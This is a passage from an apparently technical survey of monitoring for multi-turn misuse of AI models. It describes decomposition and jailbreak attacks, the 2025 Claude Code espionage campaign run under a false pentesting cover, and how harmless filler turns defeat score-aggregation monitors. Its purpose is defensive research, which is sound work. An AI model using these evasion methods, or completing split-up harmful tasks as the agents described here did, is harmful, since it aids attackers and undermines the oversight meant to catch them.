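By 2025 researchers wanted tasks that strong models refuse and weak models cannot do. Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 candidate questions, which GPT-4.1 had produced by making WMDP questions more dangerous. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong, compliant models agreed about the answer, then the 1,227 of those that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused. Removing the questions that weak models could answer left 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. The answer key is based only on agreement among strong models, so some answers may be wrong.

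On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the attacker a correct answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised that to 18.7%, and an improved form of decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Decomposition was not especially useful with models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 64.7% of the time when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked better on it than decomposition did. Decomposition lowered accuracy on questions that the target was willing to answer, so its benefit comes from getting around refusals rather than from thinking in smaller steps.

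However, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions. Many of them were evidently not acceptable by its standards, and the attack worked because it did not need those answers. A real attacker would leave a record of refusals, which a provider could use as evidence.

Brown and colleagues also measured detection using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The harmless cases were sub-questions derived from WMDP questions that models answer freely, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging questions about biology. When given one prompt at a time, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on decomposed questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

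They then judged users instead of prompts, assuming the provider could trace all of a person's queries to that person. One simple method checks a user's most recent queries, up to a fixed number below 100. It works if half the queries are harmful, but an attacker can defeat it with harmless filler. Suppose the monitor checks the last 50 queries and an attacker sends nine ordinary queries for every piece of the harmful task. Those 50 queries then include only about five pieces, however many the attacker has collected.

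A second method avoids this by keeping the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's history, whenever they occurred, and showing them to a language model. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Filler still made detection worse, because a long history of innocent queries usually contains a few that look odd, and these take up places in the list. Enough filler raised the false positive rate considerably for every detector in the study.

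Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published the second test set, DecomposedHarm, in the same year. It covers tasks for agents that use tools such as email and web browsers. It splits harmful tasks from an earlier collection into series of harmless-looking requests, which humans checked. The part for agents contains 582 harmful series and 583 benign ones. The harmful series have between three and 13 requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the original work found that monitors do better when they read the accumulated requests, and that mixing random harmless tasks into the series makes the harm harder to recognise.

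Pramod and colleagues had a language model write the agent's side of each conversation, then reran the comparison with newer models. For all nine models tested both ways, the monitor that read the whole history had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the one that read only the agent's latest message. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10% per session, reading the history raised recall per session from 81% to 98%.

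The 81% is surprisingly high, because a monitor without memory should catch almost nothing if every step is acceptable. But many of these sessions contain a step that is harmful by itself, such as sending an email designed to steal passwords, and the agent often takes it well before the labelled request. DecomposedHarm is therefore a fair test of whether history helps, but its results overstate how well monitors would do against attacks that more consistently use acceptable steps. The allowance for false positives is also generous. With an allowance of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type tested with Gemma had no usable threshold.

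Adding harmless tasks had surprisingly little effect in this rerun. Pramod and colleagues inserted an ordinary request into each gap between harmful ones with a probability of one half, adding about three requests to a typical session. Recall with Gemma fell by one to five percentage points. The results most likely differ from Brown and colleagues' because of the amount of filler. A monitor can read a whole session of ten requests, but a history of 400 queries has to be shortened, and an attacker can influence which parts are removed.

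### What followed

Newer models still have this problem. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful office and computing tasks. They gave the agents each task first whole and then in pieces, clearing the conversation between pieces. Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks arrived in pieces, the same six refused only 5.5% to 16.6% and completed 43% to 68%. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in doing the work, unrelated to safety.

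Three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the pieces benign, but some of those pieces were disguised. The program that split the tasks could hide a harmful instruction in a file and refer to it later without repeating it. A filter that opened the file might catch the instruction without keeping track of the other pieces. The agents' workspace also kept its contents when the conversation was cleared, so a defender could look there for evidence that no single transcript contains. These possible defenses make the results slightly less discouraging than the headline figures.

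### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

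The attackers built a program that divided each operation into technical jobs and handed them to separate instances of Claude. The jobs included scanning a system for weaknesses, checking whether a password worked, moving from one machine to another inside a network, and extracting data. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The program tracked the whole operation, collected results across sessions and determined the next request. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps. People made perhaps four to six such decisions per intrusion, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement.

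Besides splitting up the task, the operators pretended to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They needed the lie because stealing passwords and copying a company's database are not harmless on their own, as a question about a park is. Such work is acceptable if the network's owner has agreed to it and a crime otherwise, and no one can tell which from the request alone. The case therefore combines a decomposition attack with deception, and verifying the supposed client's permission might have stopped it without a running total of risk.

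Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have done. The announcement first said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. Anthropic did not disclose which signal led to detection, what the threshold was, or how much the attackers had done by then. It acknowledges that the cover story kept them undetected for long enough to launch the campaign. Investigators then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as they found them and warning the victims.

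This is good evidence that behaviour over time can reveal misuse even when each request looks legitimate. It is weaker evidence about quieter attackers, who could work at an ordinary customer's pace or spread their requests over accounts that Anthropic could not connect.

### If every piece is available elsewhere

A provider might reply that none of this matters much, because an acceptable answer is probably already in a textbook or on a website. Refusing to give it would inconvenience honest users without stopping the attacker, who could look it up.

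Sometimes an attacker who splits a harmful task into acceptable requests gets only help that was already available elsewhere. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and openly available models were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. They also cite the attacker who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, and who had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The case shows that dangerous people ask questions in pieces, but not that the answers made a difference, since any search engine could have answered the question about fireworks.

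Whether anything is lost depends on what the attacker could have done without the service. Brown and colleagues call the difference misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the service − success rate without it

If the attacker could complete every piece alone, the success rates with and without help would be about equal, and the uplift would be close to zero. In the biology test, the weak model scored 50.6% with GPT-5's help. That is an uplift of about 26 percentage points if the model would have scored 25% alone by guessing among four options.

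The result depends heavily on the comparison, however. The weak model in that test answered from memory, without a web search, so some of the uplift may be knowledge that a patient person could have found. The choice of baseline can also matter a lot in Kothamasu and colleagues' study, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed. That model agreed to everything and completed nothing. But one of the seven agents, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only about a quarter of the tasks when they were not split up, and it is openly available, so an attacker could run it privately.

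| What the attacker does without the six stronger agents | Success rate | Uplift from using them on split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole task to the 8-billion-parameter model | 0% | 43 to 68 points |
| Gives the whole task to Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 27 to 53 points |
| Gives the split task to Qwen3-Coder-30B | 32.0% | 11 to 36 points |

The last row assumes that the attacker can split the task without help, whereas GPT-4o did this in the experiment. One of the six stronger agents, GLM-5.3, is openly available, so an attacker with enough hardware may not need a commercial service. The objection will probably get stronger as such models improve, and a provider has to keep measuring uplift against whatever is currently available.

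The pieces of a harmful task may also be easy to find when the labour needed to use them is not. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools that it could have run itself, but Claude did the work at a speed that would have required a large team of experts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar with a set of difficult hacking exercises. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone, but it solved between 36.7% and 40% when it directed instances of the stronger GPT-5.2, each of which was given only a narrow job that looked like ordinary engineering. This kind of help may only save time for a state with plenty of hackers, but it could give a smaller group an ability it did not have.

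The argument that information is available elsewhere becomes circular when "elsewhere" means another company's chatbot. Suppose two companies' chatbots could each supply the one piece that an attacker lacks. Each company could truthfully say that refusing would change nothing because the other chatbot would answer, yet the attack would fail if both refused. Uplift measured for one provider at a time would be zero for both, so it is better to measure what the attacker gains from commercial services as a group.

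Uplift is also a property of the whole task, and some pieces may contribute far more of it than others. If a task needs five facts and three are in any textbook, a provider can give those three to everyone without adding risk. The attack fails if the attacker cannot get one of the other two, but a harmless user who needs the same fact for ordinary work is blocked as well.

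## Rules for combining scores: average, maximum, sum and running total

An aggregation rule combines the scores of many turns into one risk score for the session. The rule determines whether eight mildly suspicious turns score higher than one such turn, and whether a long harmless conversation scores higher than a short harmful one.

Three invented sessions make the differences easy to see:

- Persistent: a user attempting misuse sends eight turns that each score 0.3.
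- One-off: a harmless user sends seven turns that score 0 and then one that scores 0.3.
- Lesson: a chemistry teacher prepares classes over forty turns that each score 0.15, because the classifier reacts slightly to every mention of a reactive chemical.

A good rule would flag the persistent session but not the other two. A per-turn check with a threshold of 0.7 flags none of the three.

### Maximum and average

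The simplest rule takes the highest score in the session, max(s₁, …, sₙ). It works only if every harmful session has a turn that scores higher than any turn in a harmless session. The persistent and one-off sessions both get 0.3, so no threshold can separate them. Any filter that ends a conversation at the first turn above its threshold uses this rule.

The maximum can work well when one turn gives the attack away. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested several classifiers on multi-turn jailbreaks, with each classifier's threshold set so that it wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations. WildGuard, an openly available classifier that judged each answer without the history, let through 3.8% to 23.6% of attacks in four sets written by language models, and 34.9% and 62.9% in two sets based on human-written attacks. Those two sets also used real chats as the harmless conversations,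 which may explain part of the gap by forcing a higher threshold.

The average, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, assumes that the typical turn is what matters. It can never exceed the highest turn. Call the highest score M:

1. No score is greater than M, so s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ nM.
2. Dividing both sides by n gives average ≤ M.

An average of turn scores can't exceed the highest single score, even if some turns carry more weight than others. This limit is Corll's main argument against averaging. If every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 however long the attack lasts.

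A lower threshold would avoid the ceiling but not the more basic problem, which is that an average does not depend on the number of turns. At 0.2, the average flags the persistent session (0.30) and passes both the one-off session (0.04) and the lesson (0.15). But it flags the persistent session at its first turn, before anything has accumulated, and it would also flag someone whose only message scored 0.3.

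### Sums, with and without decay

A plain sum, s₁ + … + sₙ, does grow with the number of turns. Using it assumes that scores share a unit, that each turn adds something new, and that nothing later cancels it. A sum therefore suits a quantity such as money better than it suits suspicion, as the lesson shows. The persistent session totals 2.4 and the lesson 6.0, so any threshold low enough to flag the attacker also flags the chemistry teacher. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes at turn 7 for the attacker and turn 14 for the teacher.

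If a classifier makes the same small mistake on forty turns, the sum counts it forty times. Hardly any classifier scores every harmless turn at exactly zero, so in long sessions the sum mostly measures length, and almost any user who keeps talking will eventually cross a fixed threshold.

One remedy is to let old scores fade. With a decay factor λ between 0 and 1, the total after turn t is:

Dₜ = λ × Dₜ₋₁ + sₜ

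If every turn scores s, this total levels off at s/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.8, the lesson's total never passes 0.75, while the persistent session's total reaches 1.25 by turn eight. A threshold of 1 separates the two, and the attacker's total crosses it at turn five.

This rule assumes that recent turns are more informative than old ones. With λ = 0.8, a turn loses about half its weight every three turns, so an attacker can keep the total low by spacing out suspicious requests.

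### A running total above a reference level

Factories have long used a different running total to notice when a machine's output drifts. This method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It subtracts a reference level k from each score and never lets the total fall below zero:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

With k = 0.2, each turn of the persistent session adds 0.1, so the total reaches 0.5 at turn five and 0.8 at turn eight. Each turn of the lesson would subtract 0.05, so the total stays at zero. The one-off session reaches 0.1.

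The total cannot fall below zero, so a user cannot offset later suspicious turns by behaving well beforehand. If the attacker chats harmlessly for twenty turns before starting the persistent session, the total is still zero when the first suspicious turn arrives, and the alarm still comes after five suspicious turns. The average over all 28 turns would be 0.09.

However, the result depends heavily on k. If the classifier scored the chemistry teacher's turns at 0.25 instead of 0.15, the lesson would reach 2.0 and look much worse than the attack. A provider could set a higher reference level for conversations about chemistry, but attackers could exploit it by posing as chemistry teachers.

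*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to conversations. Its system estimates the risk r at each turn from the internal activity of a language model, converts it to log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), and uses the average log-odds in harmless conversations as the reference level. In a test on generated attacks of about five turns each, the full system caught 88.7%, with a false positive rate of 7.9% per session. Without the running total, it caught 93.8%, with a false positive rate of 13.8%, and raised the alarm slightly earlier.

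The running total therefore removed false alarms and missed more attacks. Raising the threshold would do the same, so the comparison doesn't show that the rule itself is better. Yan and colleagues also cite a 1986 proof that CUSUM gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. That proof concerns independent observations and likelihood ratios, but their log-odds scores may not be independent or be likelihood ratios.

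If the reference level equals the average score of harmless turns, those turns would push the running total up as much as down, but the floor would block some of the downward steps. The total would therefore tend to grow with the square root of the number of turns. This growth hardly matters over five turns, but it could produce many false alarms over several hundred. A reference level between the harmless and harmful averages avoids this.

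### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's own rule starts from the maximum and adds to it. The software looks for suspicious phrases, such as a claim that an administrator has approved a request, and groups them into categories with fixed weights. The session's score is:

peak + 0.45 × (matching turns ÷ all turns) + 0.15 × (categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The third term is zero if nothing matches. The bonuses are 0.2 if scores have risen over at least the last three turns, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The software caps the total at 1 and blocks the request at 0.7.

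If each of the three sessions matches only one category and earns no bonus, the persistent session scores 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, so the software blocks it. The one-off session scores 0.36 and the lesson 0.60, and the rule classifies all three correctly.

Yet the accumulation term is itself an average, the share of turns that match. Two matching turns out of two score 0.75, and so do twenty out of twenty, so the score does not depend on length, which is the flaw Corll criticises in averaging. Harmless turns also lower the score quickly. If the attacker adds two of them to the persistent session, the score falls to 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.66 and the session passes.

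The test results reported earlier, 90.8% recall and a 1.20% false positive rate per conversation, came from 10,654 conversations. Nearly all the harmless ones were real, but of the 588 attacks, Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 from phrases in a collection of single-message attacks. Of those 579, 300 combined several categories, 179 repeated one category, and 100 rose in severity after a harmless opening. Most of the attacks therefore had the variety or persistence that raises a conversation's score under this rule. It caught all 300 that mixed categories. The 54 misses included 15 of the 100 with harmless openings, and Corll attributes those 15 to the same dilution.

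Small changes in the weights also had large effects. Raising the multiplier on the matching share from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a conversation that matches a 0.3 category at every turn then reaches exactly 0.7. Corll reports tuning the weights on separate data, but the plot of that tuning lists the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, so the headline figures may somewhat overstate performance.

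Recall was zero on two other collections of attacks, one using gradual escalation in innocuous language and the other using social engineering. The weighted average also had zero recall on both. Corll considers such attacks out of scope because they contain none of the phrases the software looks for.

### Multiplying the evidence

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for choosing between two explanations with as few observations as possible. Applied to a session, it uses the same ratio that updated the odds of misuse in the earlier example, called the likelihood ratio:

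r = P(turn | misuser) ÷ P(turn | other user)

The monitor multiplies the ratios of all turns so far. It flags the session if the product reaches an upper boundary, and stops monitoring if the product falls to a lower one. If the ratios are correct and the upper boundary is 100, the monitor wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless sessions, regardless of their length.

Suppose a turn that scores 0.3 is twice as likely to come from a misuser as from a legitimate user, one that scores 0.15 is 0.9 times as likely, and one that scores 0 is 0.8 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios across the persistent session gives 2⁸ = 256, and the running product passes 100 at turn seven. The product ends at 0.42 for the one-off session and 0.01 for the lesson.

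A user who passes the boundary may still be unlikely to be a misuser. If one user in 100,000 is a misuser, the odds start at 1 to 99,999. Each turn with a ratio of 2 doubles those odds, so it takes 17 such turns to make misuse more likely than not. After the persistent session's eight turns, the probability is still only about 0.26%, so the choice of boundary has to take the base rate into account.

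The calculation also assumes that turns are independent once we know whether the user is a misuser. This is rarely true of real conversations. Someone who has asked about one oxidiser is likely to ask about another, whatever their purpose, so the second question adds little evidence. Its ratio should compare how likely misusers and other users are to ask it, given what they have already asked.

If the first turn has a ratio of 2 and each later turn has a corrected ratio of 1.1, seventeen turns multiply the odds by about 9 instead of 131,072. Reaching even odds would take about 115 turns. Treating dependent turns as independent counts the same evidence repeatedly, and multiplying the ratios compounds the error. In the chemistry lesson, for example, a provider that estimated each turn's ratio at 1.15 instead of 0.9 would get a product of 268 after forty turns and flag the teacher.

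Wald's test also assumes that the user had the same purpose from the start, so a harmless opening counts in the user's favour. Twenty turns that score 0 bring the product down to about 0.01, and the persistent session would then raise it only to about 3. A lower boundary of 0.1 would be worse, because monitoring would stop after 11 harmless turns. CUSUM avoids this by restarting the count whenever it reaches zero, so it works better for users who change purpose or hide one behind small talk.

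### What harmless turns do to each rule

An attacker can also spread harmless turns throughout the session. The padded session below adds a turn that scores 0 before each of the persistent session's eight suspicious turns. The thresholds are low enough for every rule to catch the original session.

| Rule | Threshold | Persistent | One-off | Lesson | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.25 | 0.30 (flag) | 0.30 (flag) | 0.15 | 0.30 (flag) |
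| Average | 0.2 | 0.30 (flag) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.40 (flag) | 0.30 | 6.00 (flag) | 2.40 (flag) |
| Sum with decay, λ = 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 (flag) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 (flag) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Peak plus accumulation | 0.7 | 0.75 (flag) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 256 (flag) | 0.42 | 0.01 | 43 |

Five of the rules handle the original three sessions correctly but miss the padded one. The maximum and the sum catch it, but each also flags a harmless session. Other settings would change the numbers, though the tradeoff would remain. If harmless turns lower the score, attackers can add them to lower their scores, and if they don't, small errors add up in long harmless sessions.

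The likelihood ratio could in principle avoid this problem. If misusers pad their sessions, harmless turns are about as common in their sessions as in everyone else's, so the ratio for a harmless turn is close to 1 and padding has little effect. But the provider would need to know how attackers behave, and attackers can change their behaviour.

Another option is to add up only the highest few scores. The eight highest total 2.4 in both the persistent and padded sessions, 1.2 in the lesson and 0.3 in the one-off session, so a threshold of 2 classifies all four correctly. This method resembles the list of suspicious prompts that Brown and colleagues kept for each user, and long harmless histories would probably cause the same problem.

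### Models trained on whole sessions

Instead of choosing a formula, a provider can train a model on labelled sessions and let it learn how scores combine. Mishra and colleagues compared the two approaches using three measurements at each turn:

- Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the user's original purpose and of the conversation now. It is 0 when they match.
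- Disclosure is the weighted share of sensitive details that the model has revealed. The formula squares the completeness of each profile, so that half a profile counts for much less than half.
- Refusal trend is the rate at which refusals have been falling over the last six turns.

After scaling each to between 0 and 1, their simple rule adds them with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

The test set, CRA-Bench, initially had 1,200 generated sessions of eight turns each. Half were harmful and half were harmless counterparts on the same topics. In the harmful ones, the user split up a forbidden task, wore down the model's refusals, or collected facts about a person. On 240 sessions held back for testing, the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.598, where 0.5 is random guessing. A threshold that caught about 90% of harmful sessions also flagged 66.7% of harmless ones.

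For sessions that collected personal facts, the AUC was 0.159, so the rule usually ranked the harmless session higher. The software recognised more names and places in the harmless conversations about Marie Curie and other historical figures than in the harmful ones about invented people. The refusal measurement was also crude. It relied on keywords and agreed with Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 excerpts.

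Mishra and colleagues then trained CRA-Net, a small neural network that processes a session turn by turn. Its inputs included the three measurements, reply length and a per-turn moderation score. A network like this can learn, for example, to give drift more weight while disclosure is rising. Its AUC was 0.993.

Much of that success came from quirks of the generated data. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reworded the templates behind the sessions, the AUC fell to 0.829. A second version, trained so that its internal representation would not reveal the type of attack, had an AUC of 0.919 before and after the rewording. The hardest test used a type of attack left out of training. The original network had an AUC of 1.000 on falling refusals, 0.447 on split tasks and 0.000 on personal facts, where it rated every harmless session as riskier than every harmful one. Training on more types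 of attack helped, but results on unfamiliar types remained poor.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that learned weighting beats averaging. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining turns after converting each one into a list of numbers. Averaging the lists before classification gave 75.6% recall and a false positive rate of 4.6% per session. A network that learned which turns to emphasise had 92.1% recall and a false positive rate of 2.8%. Both versions used the same kind of turn encoder, so most of the difference probably comes from how they combined the turns.

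The trained network also beat Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 78.3% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5.8%. The comparison favours the network because it had learned from 98,626 conversations, many with similar kinds of attack. Only about 4% of the attacks in its training data split a task into harmless-looking questions, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks of that kind.

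### Language models that read the transcript

A language model can also read the whole conversation and judge it directly, without a fixed formula. This method assumes that the model will recognise harm that emerges from the combination of turns. Because the model reads the words and not only the scores, it could tell the chemistry teacher from an attacker whose turns scored the same.

This worked almost perfectly on CRA-Bench, where GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 1.000. On a reworded version with five types of attack, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had AUCs of 0.996 and 0.992 without any training on the benchmark.

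Mishra and colleagues tested the detectors on 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless chats, each with three user messages. Of the two guard models, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. CRA-Net scored 0.919. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the collections that are unrelated to harm.

One of the Qwen3Guard figures must also be wrong. The study reports that Qwen3Guard has a 100% false positive rate at 90% recall on the same data, but a detector that must flag every harmless session to catch 90% of attacks cannot have an AUC above 0.95. CRA-Net's ranking carried over to human attacks much better than its threshold did. At the threshold chosen on generated data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of human attacks.

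Reading more of the conversation can even make a model worse at catching attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the history, again allowing it to stop 5% of harmless conversations. When it judged the model's answers, it missed more attacks with the history than without it in five of six test sets. In one, the share of attacks it missed rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. These attacks ended in an answer that was harmful on its own, so the earlier turns may mainly have distracted a small model.

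Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine a rating of the current message with verdicts on the history. A language model rates the message R from 1 to 5. The score is then:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

H comes from two verdicts made at the previous turn: whether the conversation up to then looked like an attack, and whether the last answer might have helped one. The multiplier reduces the weight of the history as the current message gets worse. A message rated 1 receives all of H, one rated 3 receives half, and one rated 5 receives none. The paper calls this "linear decay", although it doesn't depend on time. Older turns can still affect the score because the model that judges the history rereads it in full.

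The system adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. If the score exceeds 3.5, the system refuses that message and every later one in the session. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans over several turns, from 86.7% to 1.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 4.0% for Qwen2.5 7B.

The checks took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one graphics card, which is too slow for most chat services. The system's refusal rate on harmless prompts was also 2.8 percentage points higher than that of each model alone. That test used single prompts, so it does not measure how often the system would refuse during a long harmless conversation, where one mistaken refusal would block everything that followed.

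### When length gives the answer away

Some test sets make aggregation look easier than it is. In CoSafe, an older collection that Mishra and colleagues examined, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one. The number of user turns alone therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0.

The weighted sum of drift, disclosure and refusal trend had an AUC of 0.9999 on this collection. GPT-4o-mini, which read the text of the CoSafe conversations, scored only 0.659. Many of the comparison conversations were direct attacks in a single message, so a judge looking for harm had good reason to flag both groups. When Mishra and colleagues instead compared the same attacks with 132 harmless chats that also had three user turns, the weighted sum's AUC dropped to 0.083. Ordinary people change the subject, so their chats drifted more than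 the attacks did.

If the harmful sessions in a test set are longer than the harmless ones, a plain sum would benefit most, since longer sessions tend to have larger totals. Trained models can also learn length as a shortcut. This might explain part of Hu and colleagues' result, because their generated escalation attacks ran 9 to 32 turns and they did not include turn count as a baseline. Test sets can avoid the problem by giving harmful and harmless sessions the same length, as CRA-Bench does. Researchers who cannot match lengths can at least report how well turn count performs alone.

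### Faults in the arithmetic and faults in the scores

When a monitor misses a harmful session, one way to find the cause is to combine the same per-turn scores with a different rule. If the new rule separates the session from harmless ones, the original rule caused the miss. The maximum gives the persistent and one-off sessions the same result, although their per-turn scores are clearly different. The sum flags the chemistry teacher, but CUSUM with a suitable reference level does not. With padding, the average misses the attack, but the sum of the eight highest scores still catches it. A provider can fix failures like these by changing the rule, without changing the classifier.

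Changing the rule would not have helped with the attacks in innocuous language that Corll tested. If every turn scores zero, the maximum, average, sum, decayed sum and CUSUM are all zero. The likelihood ratio may do worse, because each zero-scoring turn can count as evidence of innocence. Scores can also point the wrong way, as the disclosure measurement did with Marie Curie, and then adding more turns only strengthens the wrong conclusion.

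The THRD experiments suggest that the scores usually matter more than the rule for combining them. Ma and colleagues tried seven combinations of weighting and summing, and attack success stayed between 0.25% and 1.96%. Removing the model that reads the history raised attack success from 1.6% to 26.1%. The two experiments used different attacks, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Shuffling the earlier turns made little difference, so the model seems to have relied more on what the user had said than on the order of the turns.

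Neither better scores nor a better rule for combining them can separate harmful users from harmless ones when both send the same messages, as the house-hunter and the stalker did. A language model that reads every word can't separate them either, because the transcripts are identical. The provider can only limit what it tells both users.

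## Budgets on what a user may be given

One way to set such a limit is to give every user a budget. To define one, the provider has to settle five things:

1. the quantity that each answer uses up, such as new facts about one private person;
2. the holder, which may be a session, an account or a verified person;
3. the period over which the system adds up what it has released;
4. the refill, meaning how much of the allowance returns and when;
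5. what happens when an answer would cost more than is left.

Suppose each account may receive up to three facts about any one private person, and the allowance resets after a year. Before answering, the system counts the facts c that the answer would reveal about that person and compares c with the remaining allowance r. If c is at most r, the system answers and reduces the allowance to r − c. Otherwise it withholds the answer and leaves r unchanged. The user who asks about the teacher learns her subject, her school and her training days, but not the name of the park, and can still ask about anything else.

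A rate limit, by contrast, counts requests regardless of what the answers contain. Asking fifty times for the name of the school uses up fifty requests but only one fact, while asking for everything in one message uses up one request and four facts. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, found that the number of queries an attack needs is almost exactly inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks about whether the attack is succeeding. The study measures that information in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A limit of 100 requests a day therefore lets through one bit a day if each reply leaks 0.01 bits, and 50 bits if each leaks 0.5.

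A budget also differs from a suspicion score, which measures evidence about the user. Mishra and colleagues count disclosed details, weighted by sensitivity, but they combine that count with how far the conversation has drifted and whether refusals have fallen. Two users who receive the same details can therefore get different scores, although they would have used the same amount of a budget.

### Secrets made of unclassified facts

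Designers of classified databases worked on this decades ago as the aggregation problem, which arises when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the traditional example of an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Similarly, an enemy learns little from one failed network circuit, but a list of all the failures may show where a single attack would bring the network down.

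The survey separates two kinds of aggregation. Cardinal aggregation concerns how many items of the same type someone holds, as with the telephone book. Data association concerns which items someone holds together, since an employee's name and salary may each be harmless while a record that connects them is sensitive. Designers can deal with data association by storing the connection in a separate table with restricted access. Ashby and colleagues found no comparably simple solution for cardinal aggregation.

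One crude remedy is to divide 1,000 records into ten blocks of 100. If any collection of more than 300 records is sensitive, each user gets access to three blocks. But a user who needs a single record from a fourth block cannot have it, even if she has read nothing else.

Keeping a running count of what each user has seen is more precise. *Views for Multilevel Database Security* (Denning, Akl and colleagues, 1987) had proposed dealing with aggregation by using views, which are stored definitions of parts of a database, such as "names of staff in room 307". *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposed a way to keep such counts for predefined secrets, even when users split a query into smaller, less conspicuous ones. For each sensitive view, the system stores the number of records it contains (N), the number a user may see (T) and the number that user has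 already seen (D). If a query would reveal M new records, the system answers only if D + M ≤ T. Each record counts toward the limit once, however often the user asks for it.

In *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, Marks, Motro and Jajodia later found a way around their own method. Their example is a telephone book with ten entries, where the secret is who works in room 307 of building 1. A user first asks who works in building 1 and gets Brown, Jones, Stevenson, Helmick and Sheets. The user then asks who works in rooms 305 and 455 of that building and gets Stevenson, Brown and Sheets. Removing those three from the first list reveals the secret names, Jones and Helmick, although neither query mentioned room 307.

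The original method did not count these queries against the user's budget. The improved one counts any query that returns names and might include people from room 307, so the first query uses two records. If the user may see only one, the system refuses the whole query. A chatbot budget needs a similar rule, because a model that rules out four of the five neighbourhoods where the teacher might live has disclosed the fifth.

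Marks and colleagues also considered the case where the institution publishes the staff list for building 1. The user then gets the first answer without using any of their budget. Their only remedy is to protect the names of everyone in the building. They acknowledge that users who pool their answers can still defeat the system, because each has a separate account.

Statistical databases raise a related problem. A company might let researchers ask for the total of a group's salaries but not for any individual's. Someone who asks for the total for ten employees, and then for nine of them, can subtract to find the tenth person's salary. One defense, called auditing, is to keep a record of the totals already given and refuse any new one that, combined with them, would reveal an individual's salary.

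A cap on the number of totals a user may receive is sometimes provably safe. Suppose each total adds up ten people's salaries, and no two totals share more than one person. To isolate one salary, a user has to cancel the other nine in a total that includes it. Each of those nine must appear in another total, and each other total can include at most one of them, so the user needs at least ten totals. A cap of nine prevents this. But if the user already knows five of the nine salaries, only four are left to cancel, and five totals may be enough.

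### Adding up privacy loss

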